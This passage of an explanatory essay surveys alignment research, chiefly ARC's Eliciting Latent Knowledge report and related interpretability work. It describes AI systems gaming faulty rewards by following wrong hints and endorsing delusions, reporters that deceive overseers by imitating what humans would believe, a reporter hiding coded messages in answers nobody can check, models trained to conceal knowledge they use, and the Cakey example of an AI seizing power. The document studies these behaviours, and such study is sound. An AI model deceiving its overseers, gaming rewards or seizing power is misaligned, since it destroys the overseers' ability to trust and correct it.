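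The experiments used three tasks with deliberately faulty rewards. In one, half of the multiple-choice questions came with a hint towards a wrong answer, and the model was rewarded for following the hint. In another, it was rewarded for agreeing with the delusions of users who trusted AI uncritically, but not with those of sceptical users. The third rewarded it for hiding flaws in word chains it had built, such as ROCK, ROLL, DICE.

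Prompts that led to frequent cheating usually described the cheating in plain English. Models trained by ordinary reinforcement learning to cheat about as often mentioned it less consistently in their written reasoning. Removing the offending instructions from a prompt generally reduced cheating and improved performance on the intended task. On two of the three tasks, though, no prompt earned as much reward as reinforcement learning did. Biddulph and Carroll suggest that some strategies may be hard to put into words, which was Barnes's worry about text. Showing the second model examples from a model trained by reinforcement learning closed part of the gap in reward.

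Some prompts also had effects that a reader might miss. An instruction to use jargon such as "Quantum" and "RFID" tended to make the model endorse users' delusions, although it looks like a rule about style. In imitative generalisation, people or models that imitate them would follow the instructions, and few people would read that one as a reason to agree with a delusion. The experiment had no such people, and it did not use a human prior to choose among prompts, since the search selected only for reward and the editing came afterwards. It therefore supports the idea that a search can express what it learns in readable text, but not the idea that human judgement can steer the search.

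Nick Cammarata's *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (2026) argues that the short, true notes needed for annotated networks mostly exist. In preliminary audits of the language model Qwen3-32B, counting each neuron's positive and negative activations separately, Cammarata and colleagues estimated that about 90% have one main job and another 7% have two related jobs. They did not yet understand about 2–4%. A 2023 OpenAI project that Cammarata had started found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure. Cammarata attributes the difference to better tools and newer models, and warns that the figures depend on what counts as one job.

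A result from an image network is closer to the husky example. Researchers had found almost no interpretable neurons in the last layer of InceptionV1, an early image classifier. Cammarata found that 99–100% of the neurons in that layer were easy to interpret after ordinary improvements to the network's design, with the same size and training data.

According to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review, Chris Potts of Stanford University considers the essay little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton, of the Alignment Research Center, estimated that researchers understand less than 0.01% of a leading model's workings. Hilton and Cammarata could both be right, since researchers could know what most neurons respond to and still understand very little about how they produce an answer together.

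Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, studied what neurons contribute to a model's output as well as what activates them, and tested their conclusions by switching neurons off or moving their outputs to other layers. A neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. For example, one neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct adds the name "John" both when the text is about the author of a Gospel and when it is about John the Ripper, a password-cracking program. An automated description of what activates this neuron omits the name, so a note can leave out something important even when everything in it is true. Shone and Dunlap also found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, though most of these represent related concepts.

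The number of notes is also a problem. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, kept only the 320 most active of the 4,096 neurons in each layer for each token (a word or part of one), and the model's prediction error rose by 2.9%. A person who wanted to follow the model that accurately would still have to consider 320 notes per layer for every token. The pseudonymous inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, applied the same limit on error to 23 open models. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number needed rose about twentyfold.

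None of these studies asked people to judge whether an annotated network was plausible as a whole, or to answer new questions with its help. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) comes closer to practical use. Shone and Dunlap chose individual neurons to detect harmful text, partly from descriptions of what activates them. These neurons generally did better than keyword search but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. They also helped an auditor find behaviours hidden in modified models. People would have to make the same kind of discovery to notice that a snow detector had been labelled as a husky detector.

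## From imitative generalisation to eliciting latent knowledge

People can label part of a network with a note such as "snow detector" only if that part corresponds to something they have a word for. During 2021 Christiano came to see translating between a model's concepts and human ones as a separate problem. Imitative generalisation would have this problem even if the rest of the method worked.

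### Christiano's posts on honest answers

In May 2021 Christiano published *Teaching ML to answer questions honestly instead of predicting human answers*. In its example, a model is given a few days of video and answers questions about what happens next, such as whether Alice will take the train home tonight. Suppose the model can predict that someone will blackmail Alice tomorrow. Christiano wanted it to report this prediction, and called a model that does so the intended model. But it could instead learn to predict what the people who write the training answers would say, which would make it what he called the instrumental model. If the blackmailer fooled those people, the instrumental model's answers would conceal the blackmail.

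Christiano had argued in "Inaccessible Information" that the instrumental model may be simpler to learn because it needs no translation. He now illustrated this with invented figures. Both versions need a model of the world, which takes N bits (a trillion). The translation takes another 10,000 bits, while predicting the answers takes only 1,000, since a good model of the world already covers how people answer questions. The instrumental model would then be 9,000 bits simpler, so training that favours simple solutions would favour it. It also scores better whenever the labellers make a mistake, because it makes the same one.

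Imitative generalisation offered a way round the first difficulty. A network would learn only the model of the world, and people would judge which translation into human concepts was plausible. Christiano still thought this was part of the solution, but he set it aside in the post and looked for a way to let one network do both jobs.

His idea was to make the translation pay for itself. Training would first settle half of the world model and both ways of answering, leaving out the facts about how people talk. It would then fill in those facts on the condition that the two ways of answering agree wherever people are reliably right. If only one in 2¹⁰'⁰⁰⁰ possible models of people meets that condition, it saves 10,000 bits, and the total becomes

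(N/2 + 11,000) + (N/2 − 10,000) = N + 1,000

This only matches the instrumental model. To favour honesty, Christiano proposed adding carefully checked examples that ordinary labellers get wrong. A follow-up based on work with him, *Answering questions honestly instead of predicting human answers*, identified many problems with the scheme and patched some of them.

In June, Christiano returned to the simplest approach in *A naive alignment strategy and optimism about generalization*, which is to train a model on questions people can answer reliably and hope it will answer the rest just as honestly. He reported that many optimistic machine learning researchers were counting on something like this. He had avoided it because he feared it would produce the instrumental model, and he still believed that a solution needed something like amplification and imitative generalisation. But he now thought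 that z would sometimes need a neural network to translate between the model's thinking and human language. Training that network brings back many of the difficulties he had hoped to avoid.

The May post had assumed that the model already needed to understand people. In *Answering questions honestly given world-model mismatches*, also from June, Christiano argued that answering as a person would could be simpler even without that head start. Let s be a state of the world as humans describe it, s′ a state as the AI describes it, and ω an observation such as a video. O(s) and O′(s′) are the videos that those states would produce. There are then two ways to answer a question q:

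HumanAnswer(q, ω) = Answer(q, P(s | O(s) = ω))

IntendedAnswer(q, ω) = Answer(q, c(P′(s′ | O′(s′) = ω)))

The first uses human beliefs P to work out what could have produced the video. The second uses the AI's beliefs P′ and then converts the result into human terms with a map c, which may be very complicated. If someone hacks a camera to show a cat in an empty room and leaves no visible trace, the first method reports a cat and the second reports a hacked camera. Christiano suggested that people might be able to read part of c, since it leads to concepts they understand, and that imitative generalisation might then help to find c. He did not see how to turn this into an algorithm.

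### The SmartVault

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) gave the problem its name and its best-known example. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which Christiano had founded after leaving OpenAI, published the report in December.

The SmartVault is a building that protects a diamond with many sensors and mechanical devices. Its owner can't work out how to operate them all, so an AI system does it. One part of the system, the predictor, takes recent camera footage and a possible sequence of actions, and predicts what the camera will show. People judge whether predicted videos look good, and the system searches for actions that lead to videos they would approve.

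Many of these sequences are too complicated for anyone to follow. A sequence might replace the diamond with a fake or tamper with the camera, and the video would still look perfect. To predict that video correctly, the predictor must model what would happen to the diamond or the camera. Eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) means getting the predictor to report such facts.

The obvious first attempt is Christiano's naive strategy. Developers add a reporter, a second output that shares the predictor's internal computation and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" They train it on cases where a weak AI operated the vault and people can tell what happened. This may produce a direct translator, which reads the answer from the predictor's model of the world. For example, if the predictor keeps track of what is at each point in space, the direct translator finds the diamond's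 position and checks whether it lies inside the vault. Training may instead produce a human simulator, which answers with what a person who saw the predicted video would believe.

The direct translator and the human simulator give the same answers in training, so the data do not favour the direct translator, which may also be the more complicated of the two. Christiano and colleagues illustrate this with Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that live or die by simple rules. People see only how many cells are alive in each large block, and they think in terms of objects that sit still, flicker or move diagonally. The AI tracks every cell. A direct translator has to store the exact pattern of cells behind each object, whereas a human simulator only has to model how people expect the objects to behave, so if the patterns are large enough, the human simulator is simpler.

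*Eliciting Latent Knowledge* presents its research as a game. A builder proposes a training strategy, and a breaker describes a situation in which it could produce a bad reporter. The situation may be unlikely, but it must be coherent, and the reporter's answer must be clearly wrong about something concrete that the predictor knows. The builder can dispute the example or propose a new strategy.

### A model without diamonds

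The builder first tries to collect better data. In one proposal, a person operates the vault, tries to fool other people and then labels what really happened. If the camera's software has 100 weaknesses and the operator exploits one of them, an observer may not think to check for it. Training on these labels would penalise a reporter that copies ordinary observers, but not one that copies an extremely thorough observer. That reporter would still miss an attack that relies on physics unknown to humans.

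In the next proposal, AI assistants trained through debate or amplification help people do science, so that people come to understand what the predictor understands. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* assumes that the assistants are honest and help as well as they can. It objects that gradient descent, the standard procedure for training networks, may acquire some knowledge with much less computation than science would need. For instance, a future version of the protein-folding system AlphaFold might take far less computation to train than a model that can explain why a protein folds as it does. The report seeks a solution that needs only slightly more computation than ordinary training, and within that limit human science might never catch up with the predictor.

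The builder then turns to imitative generalisation. Developers search for the change to people's model of the world that lets them, with AI assistance, make the best predictions, so people no longer have to discover a better model themselves. The search uses as much computation as ordinary training would have. A person who adopts the resulting model can then operate the vault and label what happens, using knowledge that science alone would not have reached in time.

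Christiano and colleagues considered this approach even more speculative than debate and amplification, and even more likely to run into important difficulties, but they granted for the sake of argument that all its technical difficulties could be overcome. The hope is that the search will teach people something new, such as facts about transistors, and leave their idea of a diamond intact. But the model that predicts best may contain nothing that corresponds to "diamond" or "robber". Or the words may remain while their meanings change, which is worse if nobody notices. People who adopt such a model can predict the video but cannot say whether the diamond is safe.

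This problem doesn't show up in the husky example because D contains the labels that people want. A z that helps them label huskies has to contain information about huskies. In the SmartVault, D contains only actions and videos. A z that predicts each video by tracking a huge number of particles can score very well even if nobody knows which particles make up the diamond. People may find such a z implausible, but the human prior counts only once, while every video adds to the likelihood.

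"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" compares this to receiving the code for a simulation of our universe, with enough computing power to run it and watch ourselves walking around. Discovering that code might have taken tens of thousands of years. Matching its parts to familiar things might take only a few years, and the right match might be obvious once someone had found it. But its authors wanted to describe how people would recognise the right match in any model, and they could not. People with an excellent z would still need a reporter for it, and training one in the naive way could again produce a human simulator.

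They call the task of matching the two sets of concepts ontology identification. According to the report, Christiano came to it through imitative generalisation. He had started with a more ominous possibility, that gradient descent would produce a capable agent with its own goals, which led him to consider using imitative generalisation to learn what such an agent knows without training the agent itself. Ontology identification was the most obvious difficulty. If the agent cares only about something simple in its own terms, such as what the camera shows, people could have its whole model of the world and still not know whether its plans were dangerous.

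### What imitative generalisation was still for

The report therefore rejects imitative generalisation as a complete route to honest answers, but still uses it in several places. One is a plan for outer alignment, which means finding a reward that people would be happy for an AI to maximise. In the report's example, an AI called Cakey is trained to make delicious cakes, and eventually seizes power and forces everyone to give its cakes top marks. To get Cakey's skills without its goal, developers would use imitative generalisation and amplification to search for instructions that let assisted humans bake equally good cakes. The best instructions might amount to "run this physics simulation", so developers would need ELK to find out what the simulation implies for people. Assisted humans could then score possible futures by whether people remain safe and free to decide later what they want,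 and a new AI would train on those scores. According to the report, ELK contains much of the difficulty of the whole plan.

Imitative generalisation might also help with learned optimisers. Training could produce a predictor that contains a smaller model of the world and uses it to choose actions, such as what to write on a scratchpad while working out a prediction. A reporter for the whole system might miss knowledge contained in the inner model. The authors suggested searching directly for the inner model, in a form that assisted humans could use. They hoped it would be easier to find than the whole system, because the whole system has to include it. Developers could then apply ELK to the inner model.

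Imitative generalisation can also be combined with regularisers, penalties that steer training towards one kind of network when several fit the data equally well. One regulariser penalises the computation needed to reach an answer. This should favour the direct translator, which can answer as soon as the predictor has located the diamond, while the human simulator has to wait for the whole video. But if a robber first rigs the camera so that no theft will ever show, a dishonest reporter can already predict that people will believe the diamond is safe. It can then answer "safe" before the predictor has computed whether the robber takes the diamond.

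That reporter still has to find the diamond in other cases, so it contains a direct translator with a shortcut added. If regularisers could force every bad reporter to have this structure, assisted humans could try to match its score by using imitative generalisation to learn the translator and the shortcuts as separate parts of z. They could then discard the shortcuts. The authors put their chance of improving regularisers enough for this below 50%. They were also unsure whether they could get imitative generalisation to work in practice, though they considered such combinations particularly promising.

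### Is the counterexample fair?

*Surprised by ELK report's counterexample to Debate, IDA*, posted in August 2022, is by a reader who had expected a fundamental objection to debate and amplification but found only that they might need too much computation. In the post's story, a guest at a yacht party admits that his SmartVault held a photograph of the room in front of the camera while it lost his diamond. His friends remind him that he had accused them of wasting their money on a vault based on debate, which cost five times as much. Someone protecting a diamond is not racing anybody, so it makes sense to pay for a reporter that can keep up with the predictor.

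The post accepts that cost may matter a great deal among AI companies, which was Christiano's concern. He told Filan in December 2021 that he feared systems whose outputs are both valuable and dangerous for reasons that people don't understand. He worried that companies that used these outputs would outcompete those that refused, and that the people willing to take the risk would end up steering humanity's future.

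But the objection weakens the case against imitative generalisation. The builder turns to it only because assisted science takes too many resources, so developers with enough resources for the science might never have to adopt an unreadable z. They would still depend on debate or amplification working, which is only an assumption in the report.

Developers might also use gradient descent only for narrow subjects, such as transistors, and keep human concepts for everything else. The authors mention this possibility but set it aside because they want a solution that works even if broad, incomprehensible models are extremely useful.

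They did not show that a severe mismatch is likely. They doubted that an AI would think purely in terms of fundamental physics, and worried more about a messy mixture of patterns that people would not recognise as concepts. As evidence, they pointed out that researchers could recognise some of what happens inside large language models but not most of it. Cammarata's 2026 estimate that about 90% of the neurons in one model have a single main function makes such a mixture seem somewhat less likely, at least in current models. But neurons with clear functions can still take part in a computation that nobody can explain.

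The authors had two main reasons for demanding a solution to the worst case. A method that works for AI at human level might fail soon afterwards, leaving little time to find another. They also expected to make faster progress this way, because they could test many strategies on paper in the time it takes to implement one. By this standard, one coherent example of ontology mismatch rules out imitative generalisation as a complete solution, though it is much weaker evidence of how often the method would fail in practice.

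### After the report

Christiano put the chance that worst-case ELK is solvable at perhaps 50%, and the chance of major progress within a year at 25%. In January and February 2022, ARC offered prizes for new proposals. It received 197 proposals and awarded 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000 and 24 honourable mentions of $1,000, totalling $274,000. Barnes and Nate Thomas were among the winners, with a proposal to train a sequence of reporters.

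To win a prize from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a proposal had to overcome the counterexamples ARC had already listed, but it did not have to solve the problem. ARC's *ELK prize results* describes new counterexamples to winning ideas. Several entrants wanted to reward a reporter when its answers help a second AI with a task, since true answers should be useful. But a reporter could hide coded information in answers that nobody can check, such as answers about the dark side of the moon. Sam Marks proposed penalising sudden changes in a reporter's answers. If a robber puts up a fake picture a little faster on each attempt, a human simulator will say the diamond is gone until the picture goes up between two camera frames, and then abruptly say it is safe. However, the predictor might store its knowledge as sentences, where adding "not" changes the meaning a great deal, so even a direct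 translator's answers would change suddenly. ARC was impressed by the number and quality of the entries, but had already considered most of the approaches.

In "Eliciting Latent Knowledge", ARC's researchers were most excited about examining why a reporter's answers are consistent. Both kinds of reporter may say that a diamond in the room after ten minutes is probably still there after eleven. With a direct translator, the reason might be a strong connection between two neurons in the predictor, one for each time. A human simulator is consistent largely because it looks for a story people would find consistent. This interest later led ARC to study heuristic arguments, which are mathematical explanations of a network's behaviour that fall short of proof. By 2025 its researchers were asking whether such explanations could predict a network's average output as accurately as running it on random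 inputs.

Other researchers have built benchmarks for ELK and searched language models' internal activity for their beliefs. In 2025, Bartosz Cywiński and colleagues trained models to use a fact, such as the user's sex, while denying that they knew it, then compared ways of extracting it. The researchers in experiments like this know the hidden fact and can state it in ordinary words, so the experiments do not test what happens when a model lacks human concepts. Neither these experiments nor ARC's work on heuristic arguments relies on imitative generalisation.
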